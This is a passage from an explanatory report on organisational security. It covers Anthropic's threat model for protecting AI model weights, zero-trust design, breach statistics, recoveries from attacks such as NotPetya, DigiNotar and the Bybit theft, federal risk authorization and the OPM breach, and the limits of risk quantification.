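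Anthropic has published a list of the attackers it plans for. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes it from the company's security standard for models at its third safety level, ASL-3. The standard aims to protect the weights of these models from most attempts by activists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It covers state hackers only when they use broad, untargeted methods, so it excludes an intelligence service that develops a new attack specifically for Anthropic.

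The standard also excludes some employees. Anthropic (2026) records that in May 2025 the company excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider whom a state has recruited or coerced. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. The change therefore excluded a senior engineer acting alone, whom the standard had previously covered, at least on paper.

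The critical post argues that "corporate espionage teams" must include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which run data centres that AI developers use. If so, Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from companies that might have physical access to the machines holding them. The dispute that followed was partly about whether a data centre's employees count as insiders. A threat model can list every type of attacker and still leave it unclear which type a particular person is.

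The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as those for ASL-3, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". It is also funding research, begun by April, into unusual ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers.

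Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are stricter. Once AI can do the work of a top research team, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing a model. Developers should also be protected from malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4 security, but says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

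Thiergart and colleagues chose SL5 for almost the same situation, a developer close to automating its own research. By RAND's definitions, SL4 should stop most of a leading state's standard operations but not its top-priority ones, and a model that could replace a research team would probably be a top priority. Anthropic's recommendation makes more sense if fewer states are trying to steal the model. Anthropic suggests that developers prepare for the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, and says that members would not need to treat each other as threats.

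## How do organisations survive a breach?

Few organisations will face a leading state's top-priority operation, but many will have an intruder on their network at some point. The outcome depends on how far the intruder gets, how soon somebody notices, and whether anyone can repair the damage.

Engineers who assume breach often use a design called zero trust. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* contrasts it with the older practice of putting strong defences around the edge of a network and few inside. It compares the older design to an airport, where passengers who have passed security can wander around the whole boarding area. In a zero-trust network, being inside does not by itself give anyone access. Engineers put a checkpoint as close as they can to each database, program and machine, and they design each one on the assumption that an attacker may already be on the network.

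### One stolen password

Suppose a stock clerk at the online shop types her password into a fake login page. In the older design, the thief logs in with it and can then try to break into every machine on the shop's network.

In a zero-trust design, the thief's request goes to a gateway, which passes it to a "policy engine", a program that applies the shop's access rules. The rules require a hardware key as well as the password, and a laptop that the shop has registered and kept up to date, so a thief who has only the password cannot get past the gateway.

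The thief therefore phones the clerk, pretends to be from the IT department, and talks her into installing a program that gives the thief control of her laptop. The thief's requests now come from the right laptop with the right key plugged in, so the system accepts them. The next obstacle is least privilege, the rule that each account can do only what its owner's job requires. The clerk can change stock levels but cannot open the customer database, so the thief cannot open it either.

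The thief now needs a more powerful account. The shop has used network segmentation, dividing its network into parts with a gateway between them, so the thief can reach the stock server from the clerk's laptop but not the administrators' machines or the payment system. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, from the telecoms company Verizon, examines 176 known techniques for gaining extra permissions or stealing more credentials. Limiting permissions helps against about 65 percent of them, and installing software fixes helps against only about 10 percent.

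The checks continue after login. If the clerk's account starts downloading supplier contracts at three in the morning, which she has never done, the policy engine can require a new login or end the session. It also logs the request. The shop keeps its logs on a separate system because an intruder who controls a machine can erase that machine's records.

Least privilege and segmentation block some of a thief's routes and lengthen the others, which makes detection more likely. If each step has a 10 percent chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on, the shop will catch a thief who needs three steps about 27 percent of the time, and one who needs 20 steps about 88 percent of the time. This assumes that the alarms are independent. A thief who knows which actions raise them will be caught less often.

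Once somebody notices the attack, the shop contains it by disabling the clerk's account and disconnecting her laptop. Changing her password is not enough, because thieves also copy the small files that keep a browser logged in. The staff then try to evict the thief. They look for every other way back in, such as a new account or a hidden program, and try to remove them all at once, since a thief who loses one may switch to another. Finally, they reinstall the software on the affected machines and restore the data from copies made before the break-in.

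An attacker who steals an employee's login can still see whatever that employee could. In NIST's example, a stolen human resources login would still open the employee database. The policy engine also becomes a valuable target, since an attacker who controls it can approve their own requests. If it breaks down, nobody can work. NIST and 24 collaborators have built 19 example zero-trust systems from commercial products. These demonstrations suggest that organisations can build such systems, but they are weak evidence of how well the systems hold up against real attackers.

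### Fourteen days or 183

The newest figures on breaches come from three annual studies. Verizon gathers cases from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurance brokers. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on investigations by Mandiant, a Google company that victims hire after an attack. IBM (2026) sponsors a study in which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at breached organisations.

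| Study | Sample | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | More than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, November 2024 to October 2025 | Attacks that failed, breaches nobody noticed, and many that victims kept secret |
| Mandiant | Targeted attacks that it investigated in 2025 | Victims who hired someone else or nobody, and intruders nobody found |
| IBM | 602 organisations, March 2025 to February 2026 | Breaches of fewer than 2,590 or more than 115,380 records, and probably victims that closed down |

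None of the three can show how likely an organisation is to suffer a breach, because none counts the organisations that avoided one. Verizon found ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, in 48 percent of breaches. In an appendix, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns against treating this as a 48 percent chance of being hit. The figure is a share of the attacks that succeeded, were noticed and became known to one of Verizon's contributors. Verizon adds that its sample may over-represent ransomware because those cases are easy to find. Of the ransomware victims, 69 percent did not pay, so they either had another way to recover or accepted the loss.

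Intruders in Mandiant's cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for spies and for North Koreans who get themselves hired as remote IT workers. Victims found the first evidence in 52 percent of cases, and outsiders told them in 34 percent. In the other 14 percent, the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand money. One hidden program, BRICKSTORM, stayed in place for an average of 393 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they found BRICKSTORM, they had no record of how the intruder got in.

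IBM's figure is much higher. The organisations in its study took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Part of the gap probably comes from comparing a median with a mean. If five victims find their intruders after 2, 5, 14, 100 and 794 days, the median is 14 days and the mean is 183. The samples also differ, since IBM's study has included accidents as well as attacks.

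The average breach in IBM's study cost a record $4.99 million. Breaches that lasted less than 200 days cost $4.32 million on average, and longer ones cost $5.65 million. SecureWorld concludes that speed saves money. It probably does, but part of the difference may arise because serious breaches take longer to clean up, and IBM sells products marketed as shortening breaches. Recovery can also be slow. CyberScoop (2025) reported that nearly two thirds of the organisations in the previous year's study were still recovering when Ponemon interviewed them.

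### The machine in Accra

On 27 June 2017, a program called NotPetya wrecked most of the Windows computers at Maersk, a Danish company with nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. Western governments blame Russia's military, which was attacking Ukraine. The attackers had hidden NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program that ran on a computer in Maersk's Odessa office.

NotPetya used an exploit stolen from the US National Security Agency to enter machines that lacked Microsoft's fix. It also read passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to machines that had the fix. Segmentation would have slowed the spread, and some of Maersk's IT managers had asked for more of it the year before, according to Andy Greenberg in *Wired*. Maersk's security chief, Andy Powell, later said in a talk reported by Dark Reading that the attack ruined 49,000 laptops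 and did most of its damage in seven minutes.

NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare* (Bekker, 2018) describes the demand as a disguise for a program that left computers unrecoverable. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025), Microsoft did find a way to break the encryption, but it worked on only one device at a time, which was far too slow. Maersk still had backups of much of its data because its mainframes and central storage were unaffected.

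Maersk did not have its directory, the database that lists every user and machine and what each may access. Without it, a restored server cannot check who should be allowed in. Maersk kept copies on about 150 machines around the world, which constantly updated one another. This protected the directory against accidents, but not against an attack on all the machines at once.

One copy survived, in Accra, because a power cut had taken the machine offline before NotPetya reached it. The office's internet connection was so slow that sending the data to Britain would have taken days, and none of its staff had a British visa. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) quotes Greenberg's account of how an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London.

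Accounts differ on where the machine was. Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* relays a talk in which Powell apparently placed it in Lagos, and BTW Media notes that the Ghana story comes from a journalist, not an official investigation. In both versions, the recovery depended on a machine that happened to be switched off.

Maersk needed nine days to recover its directory, according to Sean Deuby, who works for a company that sells directory recovery. Maersk's chairman said staff reinstalled 45,000 computers, 4,000 servers and 2,500 programs within ten days. Meanwhile, the ships kept sailing, and staff handled much of the cargo by hand. BTW Media puts the loss at $250 million to $300 million, which was about 1 percent of Maersk's revenue that year.

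Mandiant reports that ransomware gangs now map a victim's backups and delete them before locking anything, and that they also attack the systems that manage logins. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, recommends storing backups where nobody can alter them and outside the control of the main directory, so that a stolen administrator's account cannot reach them. A company that did this would not have to rely on luck, as Maersk did when a power cut saved its surviving copy.

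### Cards, insurers and police

Maersk did most of its own repairs. Victims of smaller crimes often depend on others to make the loss disappear.

If thieves take 100,000 card numbers from the shop, the banks can cancel the cards and send out new ones, which makes the stolen numbers useless. At an illustrative $5 each, this costs $500,000. Banks can also reverse many fraudulent payments, because they keep the accounts and have agreed on rules for correcting them. American law decides who bears the loss. A credit-card holder owes at most $50 for a thief's purchases. A debit-card holder who reports a lost card within two business days also owes at most $50, but one who waits may owe $500, and one who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days may have no protection against later withdrawals. These remedies don't work for things that nobody can replace, such as a patient's diagnosis or the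 fingerprints that intruders took from the US Office of Personnel Management.

Insurance can pay for a loss that nobody can reverse, if the insurer accepts the claim. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for damage from NotPetya, but its insurers refused to pay because they considered the attack an act of war. Courts in New Jersey sided with Merck, and the last insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack. In 2022, while the case was still in court, Lloyd's of London told its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from ordinary cyber policies, so a company hit by a similar attack may now get nothing.

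The police occasionally recover large sums. Verizon notes that in October 2025, American authorities seized nearly 130,000 bitcoins, worth about $15 billion, from a Cambodian group they accused of investment fraud. But investigations take years, and most victims need the money sooner.

### 531 false certificates

Websites also have a recovery system. When you visit your bank's site, your browser checks its certificate, a digital document that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs it. In 2011, browsers accepted certificates from hundreds of authorities, and almost any of them could issue one for any site.

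DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority that also served the Dutch government. An intruder entered its network in June 2011 and within weeks reached the machines that signed certificates. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that all these machines belonged to one Windows domain, so a single login with a weak password opened every one. DigiNotar had not updated the software on its public web servers, and it had no secure central log.

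The intruder issued at least 531 false certificates, including one that covered all of Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it missed the one for Google. It did not warn the public or the browser makers. During August, somebody used the Google certificate to intercept connections in Iran. Fox-IT counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered it, more than 99 percent of them Iranian. The interceptors could probably read the email of people using those addresses.

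An Iranian user exposed the attack at the end of August by asking on a Google forum about a warning in Chrome. Chrome had a built-in list of the authorities that could vouch for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it.

An authority normally revokes a false certificate by adding it to a list that browsers consult. DigiNotar could not do this reliably, because it did not know everything the intruder had signed. Most browsers also accepted a certificate if they could not reach the list, so an attacker who controlled the connection could block the check. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft therefore stopped their browsers from accepting any DigiNotar certificate, most of them within days.

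This also disabled thousands of genuine certificates, including those on Dutch government websites, but the web worked as before for everyone who didn't rely on them. The government asked browser makers to spare its own branch of DigiNotar. It dropped the request on 3 September, after hearing Fox-IT's findings, and took over the company's operations. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands by about a week so that agencies could get certificates elsewhere. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

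Comodo, a much larger authority, had a breach in March of the same year, but browsers continued to trust it. An attacker used a partner's account to obtain nine false certificates, but Comodo identified all nine within hours and told the browser makers. Its size may also have helped, because cutting it off would have broken far more websites.

### A theft nobody could reverse

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether, a cryptocurrency, from the Dubai-based exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Verizon estimates that North Korean hackers stole $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency that year, so Bybit's loss was nearly three quarters of the total.

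Bybit kept the ether in a wallet that needed several people's approval for any transfer. The thieves broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers, and altered the web page that the approvers saw. The page showed a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. Requiring several approvals added little protection because all the approvers relied on the same page.

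No bank could cancel the transfer. Thousands of independent computers keep the record of who owns which ether, and changing it requires most of the people who run them to agree. They agreed to change it once, in 2016, after a theft of about $50 million from an investment fund. That thief had to wait several weeks under the fund's rules before moving the money, which gave them time to debate and change the software. Bybit's thieves could move the money immediately. Two months later, according to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, less than 4 percent of it was frozen and about 28 percent had become untraceable.

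Bybit survived anyway. Customers made more than 350,000 withdrawal requests within hours, and Bybit kept paying them. Within three days it had replaced the missing ether with loans, large deposits and purchases.

### What the survivors had

Four conditions explain most of the difference between these outcomes: a clean copy of what the attacker damaged, a trusted party the breach had not reached, time to act, and a loss that somebody could pay for or undo.

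| | Clean copy | Trusted party outside the breach | Time to act | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk | One directory, by luck | Suppliers who could still sell it computers | Ten days of working by hand | Paid |
| DigiNotar | No trustworthy record of what it had signed | Browser makers, whom it did not warn | Nearly six weeks, mostly wasted | Its reputation, which was its whole business |
| The web | Certificates from other authorities | Browser makers | Days | Mostly undone |
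| Bybit | No help, since the thieves had the ether itself | Lenders | Hours to reassure customers, days to borrow | Paid but not undone |

An organisation doesn't need all four to survive. Bybit could not undo the theft, but it had enough credit to cover the loss. DigiNotar had plenty of time, and if it had told the browser makers in July, it would have protected many Iranians, even if the company had still failed.

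The trusted party is the hardest to replace, because it often supplies the other three. It keeps the spare copy, lends the money or delays the payment. It can do this only if the same attack has not hit it, and that condition would also matter in recovering from an AI failure. Maersk could buy thousands of new computers because NotPetya had not stopped its suppliers from selling them. If most large companies had lost their networks that week, Maersk would have been competing with all of them for the same machines and engineers.

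When an organisation survives a breach, it can also be easy to overlook what other people lost. Bybit's customers got their money, but the thieves kept most of what they had taken. Browser makers could make the false Google certificate useless overnight, but could do nothing about the email that somebody in Iran had already read.

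## Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable?

After a breach, a company may find it hard to say who decided to run a system with known weaknesses, but American federal agencies have to name that person in advance. Before an agency switches on a new computer system, a senior manager called the authorizing official must sign an authorization to operate, which allows the system to run despite its residual risk.

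### Seven steps to a signature

Agencies follow a procedure called the Risk Management Framework, which NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) divides into seven steps. Suppose an agency wants to let people apply for disability benefits online.

1. Prepare: the agency assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate and works out who depends on the system.
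2. Categorize: staff judge how much harm would follow if somebody stole or altered the applicants' medical evidence, or if the site stopped working.
3. Select: they choose a set of controls, the framework's word for protective measures, and adapt it to the site.
4. Implement: engineers put the controls in place and record how they did it.
5. Assess: assessors test whether the controls work as intended.
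6. Authorize: the authorizing official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
7. Monitor: staff keep checking the controls and watch for changes in the system and the threats to it.

At the sixth step, the system's owner, the manager in charge of running it, puts together a package for the official. It contains the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports and a list of planned repairs. The owner can add a rebuttal but cannot change the assessors' original findings. The owner and the official must be different people, to avoid a conflict of interest (NIST, 2021). A deputy can do most of the official's work, but only the official can accept the risk.

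Another conflict of interest remains because the official is typically a manager responsible for the work that the system supports. Refusing to sign will soon bring complaints from people waiting for their benefits. If the official signs and someone later breaks in, the official may already have left the job.

### Signing with known flaws

Suppose the assessors find three flaws in the benefits site. Staff can log in without a second factor, some server software is out of date, and the old mainframe that stores the records cannot encrypt them.

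The official might insist on the second login factor before the site opens. The software update could go into a "plan of action and milestones", which lists the tasks, the resources they need and the owner's deadline for finishing them. Replacing the mainframe might take years, so the official could accept that flaw as residual risk. An accepted flaw stays in the assessment report, and staff watch for changes that make it more dangerous, but it doesn't need an entry in the plan and so has no deadline.

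The signed decision comes with conditions and usually an expiry date. If the risk is unacceptable and the agency can't reduce it right away, the official must refuse to authorize the system, and if it is already running, it has to stop. NIST allows no "interim" authorization for systems that aren't ready, though an official can approve a short test in real conditions.

Events such as a newly discovered vulnerability, a major change to the system or a new authorizing official can reopen the decision. An agency that monitors its systems well enough can drop the authorization's expiry date. The official then reviews new evidence at set intervals to confirm that the risk is still acceptable.

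### Faster evidence

The American military used its own version of this framework, and many people there came to see the signature as the end of the work. Shery Thomas, a Navy technology official, told GovCIO Media & Research that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of "a three-year approval process".

On 24 September 2025, the Department of War (2025), as the Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense, announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the old framework. The department said the old framework's static checklists and manual processes left systems vulnerable and delayed new equipment. The replacement has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and relies much more on automatic monitoring.

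The *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a chart from the Defense Department's chief information officer, matches each phase to steps of the old framework. Authorization falls under the "onboard" phase, so officials still have to accept risk. During operations, a watch officer can disconnect a system if its risk becomes too high. This power may matter more than the new phase names, because an official who reviews a system every three years cannot respond to an exploit that appears between reviews.

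Contractors welcomed the plan but wanted details. According to AFCEA's *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan and funding. Magdalena LoGrande, a security engineer at a defence company, asked whether the change was cosmetic, since the old framework had already been moving in this direction. She also noted that an authorization is neither necessary nor sufficient for a system to be secure. A December memo from the U.S. Army (2025) still listed the old framework's governing instruction among its references.

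Civilian agencies have gone further with cloud services, which they rent from outside companies. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews these services so each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. Its new scheme, FedRAMP 20x, replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks of "key security indicators". In the first pilot, 26 providers submitted services, which FedRAMP (2025) said was more than its former authorization board had processed in four years.

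A second pilot, for services that handle more sensitive data, ended in March 2026. New rules followed in June, and in November FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full certification at Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level. It is still consulting on a pilot for the more demanding Class D. Under the new rules, a provider's initial application must show the state of its service, based on checks made within the previous seven days (FedRAMP, 2026).

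In May, FedRAMP also renamed its own approval from "authorization" to "certification". GovDataHosting's *FedRAMP 20x and New Certification Classes* explains that FedRAMP certifies a service, but each agency still has to authorize its use. This division of labour is sensible because a certification program can check every week that a provider encrypts its data, but it cannot determine how much harm a leak of an agency's applicants' medical records would do, or whether the convenience of the service is worth the risk.

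### Two ways to lose $600,000 a year

An official needs some idea of a risk's size to judge whether it is worth taking. In 1979 the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, recommended that federal agencies use a measure called annual loss expectancy, which is the cost of one incident multiplied by the number of incidents expected per year.

Imagine a mid-sized firm that could lose up to $50 million before going bankrupt. It faces two risks with the same annual loss expectancy.

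| | Ransomware in one office | Failure that ruins its customers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one incident | $3 million | $1 billion |
| Incidents expected per year | 0.2 | 0.0006 |
| **Annual loss expectancy** | **$600,000** | **$600,000** |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | 86% | 0.6% |
| Effect on the firm | A bad year | Bankruptcy |

The firm can treat the ransomware as a running cost. It will probably pay for about two incidents in ten years, so it can reasonably budget for the average loss. That doesn't work for the billion-dollar failure, because the firm will either lose nothing or go out of business.

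An insurer could make the two risks more alike. If 10,000 such firms each paid $600,000 a year, the insurer would collect $6 billion and could expect about six claims of $1 billion each. But this works only if the failures are roughly independent. If one flaw ruined the customers of all 10,000 firms at once, the claims would come to $10 trillion. The average loss is therefore misleading unless somebody can survive each loss and keep bearing the risk.

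### Simulating a hundred thousand years

A single average also hides how uncertain the estimates are. Jack Jones, then security chief at the insurer Nationwide, developed a method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) in the early 2000s to deal with this. Analysts estimate the frequency and size of losses as ranges. They usually break the frequency into the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed. They can also break the size of a loss into parts, such as repairs, lost business and fines.

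For the ransomware, the firm's analysts might estimate two to six serious attempts a year, most likely four, each with a 2 to 8 percent chance of success, most likely 5 percent. A successful attack might cost between $500,000 and $9.5 million, most likely $2 million. A computer then draws a value from each range, works out the losses for one simulated year, and repeats this perhaps 100,000 times.

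With a common choice of curve for these ranges, the average loss is again $600,000 a year. But the firm loses nothing in about 82 percent of the simulated years, and more than $5 million in about 3 percent. These percentages are much more useful than the average to someone deciding how much cash to keep in reserve.

The billion-dollar failure never appears in this simulation, because the analysts set the largest possible loss at $9.5 million. They could add it as a separate scenario with an annual probability of 0.0006, but a run of 1,000 simulated years would have a 55 percent chance of missing it. A longer run would fix that problem but would not show whether the 0.0006 estimate was right.

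### Green, amber and red

Many organisations skip the arithmetic and use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Staff place each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour shows the risk's priority. NIST's guide to risk assessment includes such a table.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps less than 10 percent. It can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

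Suppose a risk matrix rates a yearly chance below 10 percent as low and one from 10 to 50 percent as medium, and rates any loss from $1 million to $10 million as medium. An 11 percent chance of losing $1.1 million is medium on both scales. A 9 percent chance of losing $9 million is low on likelihood and medium on severity, so it gets a lower priority, even though its expected loss of $810,000 a year is nearly seven times the first risk's $121,000.

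Cox found that risk matrices can be "worse than useless" when the severe risks are rare and the frequent ones are mild, because they may lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Security risks often follow this pattern. A matrix may also put every loss above $10 million in the top row, so a loss the firm can survive gets the same severity rating as one that destroys it.

More precise numbers would not remove all of Cox's worries. In another 2008 paper, about terrorism, he argued that analysts go wrong when they assign a fixed probability to an intelligent opponent's actions. Such an opponent may respond to better defences by switching to another route, as the online shop's gang did.

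### 1,361 digits of pi

Officials also have trouble knowing which controls they could do without. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, says this is because a break-in shows that a system was insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. If nobody breaks into the benefits site for ten years, it may be secure, or the right attacker may not have tried.

It follows that nobody can refute the claim that a system is insecure without a particular control. To refute it, you would have to show that some system without the control is secure, and you can never establish that a system is secure. Evidence of new attacks can justify adding controls but not removing them, so the list of controls gets longer.

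In a talk on the same subject, Herley calculated how much people would have to memorise to follow standard password advice. With a different random 40-bit password for each of 100 accounts, a person would have to memorise 4,524 random bits, including which password goes with which account, which is about as hard as learning 1,361 digits of pi. Hardly anyone does this, so people ignore some of the advice, with no guidance on which part matters most. Herley concludes that claims like these leave no systematic way to rank defences.

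*Guarantees in Security (2024)* suggests treating security claims more like scientific theories, which people revise when somebody finds a counterexample. This works for the claim that a system is secure, because a successful attack is a counterexample, but it doesn't help the official test whether a control is necessary before dropping it.

Herley's argument applies to security when it is treated as all-or-nothing. Comparing similar organisations with and without a control could test the claim that it halves break-ins. Evidence could also count against an estimate of 0.2 incidents a year. Putting numbers on risk therefore partly answers Herley, provided that somebody checks the numbers.

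### How good are the numbers?

Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) reviewed research from 1981 to 2008 on measuring security and found that researchers had seldom tested their methods against real outcomes. FAIR has become popular since then, but there seems to be no large public study comparing its forecasts with the losses that followed.

Researchers have had some success in predicting which organisations will suffer a security incident. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Yang Liu and colleagues used signs visible from outside an organisation, such as badly configured servers and malicious traffic coming from its network. Their model flagged about 90 percent of the organisations that later had an incident and about 10 percent of those that did not. If only one organisation in 100 has an incident in a given period, about 11 of every 12 that the model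 flags will be false alarms. An insurer with thousands of customers can use such a forecast more easily than an official responsible for one system.

The size of a loss is harder to predict. In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky found that a typical data breach cost the organisation about $170,000, but the average was nearly $6 million because a few enormous losses made up most of the total. His cost figures covered about 600 breaches, so one more loss of $500 million would have raised the average by about 14 percent.

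The probability of a rare disaster is the hardest to estimate. Suppose the firm's analysts put the probability of the billion-dollar failure at 0.0006 a year, but the true figure is 0.006. The annual loss expectancy should then be $6 million instead of $600,000. The firm would still have a 94 percent chance of getting through ten years without the failure, and the analysts would have no reason to suspect a mistake. They could look at hundreds of similar firms over several years, but by then the attackers might have changed.

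These estimates are therefore least reliable where a mistake would do the most damage, and most reliable for frequent, modest losses, where a mistake does little harm and soon becomes obvious.

### Eleven systems without a signature

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had a more basic problem than bad estimates. It carried out background investigations for most federal security clearances, and its files recorded applicants' debts, drug use, mental health treatment and foreign friends.

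OPM's inspector general, an independent auditor inside the agency, had criticised the agency's management of security since 2007. In November 2014, the inspector general reported that 11 of the 21 OPM systems due for authorization that year were running without a valid one. Two of the 11 supported about 65 percent of the systems OPM operated itself, and two more belonged to the division that handled background investigations. The inspector general recommended that the director consider shutting down systems with no valid authorization, but OPM kept them running.

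By then, intruders had copied the clearance files. According to a 2016 report by the House Oversight Committee, the Department of Homeland Security warned OPM about an intruder in March 2014. OPM's staff watched that intruder for two months before evicting them, but didn't notice that another had entered in early May with a contractor's stolen login. The second intruder copied the background investigation files that summer, personnel records in December and fingerprints the following March. OPM discovered the breach in April 2015.

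The files covered 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of them, mostly applicants' spouses or partners, had never applied for a clearance. American officials have blamed Chinese hackers.

OPM already knew about serious weaknesses, including that none of its 47 major applications required staff to log in with their government identity cards. An official's signature would not have kept the intruders out, but a proper review would have forced an official to fix such weaknesses, explicitly accept them or switch the systems off. Without a review, OPM ran the risk without anyone having to declare it acceptable.

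Katherine Archuleta, OPM's director, told Congress that she had weighed the advice to shut systems down against the services they provided, such as paying retired federal workers. Losing those services would have done real harm, and an official might reasonably have accepted some risk to avoid it. But in the same month that OPM discovered the breach, its chief information officer extended every expired authorization, and every one due to expire before October 2016, without new assessments. The inspector general objected that up to 23 systems might go without a thorough check. Authorizations provide very little protection if an agency can extend them whenever a review is inconvenient.

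### Whose risk is it?

Archuleta resigned in July 2015. The people whose data the intruders took could not get their privacy back. In 2022, the government and the contractor agreed to pay $63 million to settle a lawsuit, about $3 for each of those people, although only those who could show a financial loss were eligible.

Companies can also accept risks that fall mainly on others. The firm with $50 million can lose no more than that, so the billion-dollar failure costs its owners an average of only $30,000 a year. The other $570,000 falls on customers and anyone else the failure harms. A defence costing $100,000 a year that prevented the failure entirely would save everyone taken together an average of $500,000 a year, but it would leave the owners $70,000 a year worse off. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described this as the problem of the "judgment proof" party, which cannot pay for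 all the harm it might cause. The same problem could arise for AI developers, who now publish reports accepting the remaining risk from their models.

NIST tells officials to consider the risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation, as well as to their own agency. But those individuals have no part in the decision, and they usually can't find out about it afterwards. Agencies protect authorization packages as sensitive documents, with good reason, because a package lists the system's flaws.

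Asking everyone for permission would not work either, because if each person could veto any risk to themselves, nobody could drive past anyone's house. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed instead that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. You accept other people's driving because you benefit from living in a society with cars and because the same traffic laws restrain everyone.

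By this test, OPM had a reasonable case for holding an applicant's file, since the applicant wanted a job that required a clearance. Its case for holding information about the applicant's spouse was weaker, since the spouse may have benefited from the salary but never agreed to appear in the file. OPM had no good reason to expose either of them to more risk than its own rules allowed.

The rules could be stricter about how much risk an organisation may accept. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial hazards, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as generally intolerable for members of the public, however useful the activity. A factory manager cannot accept a higher risk on the neighbours' behalf. The Risk Management Framework sets no such limit. Each organisation decides how much residual risk to tolerate, including risk that other people will bear.

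## What happens when an attack falls outside the threat model?

An official can accept a risk only if somebody has noticed it. OPM at least knew about its weaknesses. In other cases, capable people carefully listed possible attacks and then suffered one they hadn't listed, so nobody had assessed the risk, accepted it or planned a response.

Engineers may underestimate an attacker's abilities, overlook a channel that can leak secrets, trust someone who turns out to be hostile, or misjudge how much an attacker wants the target. Many of the best-known failures involve more than one of these mistakes.

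### The part nobody X-rayed

American security staff missed the sixteen bugged typewriters in Moscow and Leningrad mainly because they underestimated Soviet engineers. According to *Learning from the Enemy*, a National Security Agency (NSA) history of the case (Maneki, 2012), the staff believed that the Soviets spied on the embassy only with hidden microphones.

Inspectors came close to discovering the bugs in 1978, when they found an antenna in the embassy's chimney but never worked out its purpose. A technician also checked some typewriters that year, but X-rayed only the motor and the parts around the power switch. The technician had assumed that a bug would draw its power from the machine, but most of the bugs then in place ran on batteries.

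The Soviets seem to have known how the inspectors worked. Soviet operators could switch the bugs off during an inspection, and the bugs transmitted in short bursts in the same frequency band as Soviet television stations. Much of the Americans' detection equipment dated from the 1950s.

The first bug reached Moscow in October 1976, and almost seven years passed before the NSA had a good reason to look for it. According to Crypto Museum, the ally that tipped off the Americans was France, whose intelligence service found a similar device in a teleprinter at its Moscow embassy in January 1983. The NSA heard about it that August. The next spring it shipped about ten tons of new equipment to Moscow so it could take the old machines home and examine them. On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician noticed an extra coil on one typewriter's power switch and X-rayed the whole machine. He later said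 that after so many X-rays he could easily have missed the coil.

Nobody knows how much the Soviets read. The State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years, so the FBI could not find out who had used the bugged typewriters. The bugs couldn't detect spaces or hyphens, but little else limited the damage until the NSA found them.

The Soviets had already guarded against this attack in their own embassies. They banned their staff from typing classified documents on electric typewriters, and they sent manual ones from Moscow in diplomatic pouches, which customs officers may not open. Maneki thinks Soviet agents most likely bugged the American machines while Soviet customs had them. If so, the Americans could have prevented the bugging by sending their typewriters in diplomatic pouches too.

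### A key and a stopwatch

In *Announce*, a message to an online mailing list, the cryptographer Paul Kocher (1995) warned that attackers could find secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to process messages. Public-key cryptography was then about nineteen years old, and its designers had mostly worried about what an attacker could learn from the messages themselves.

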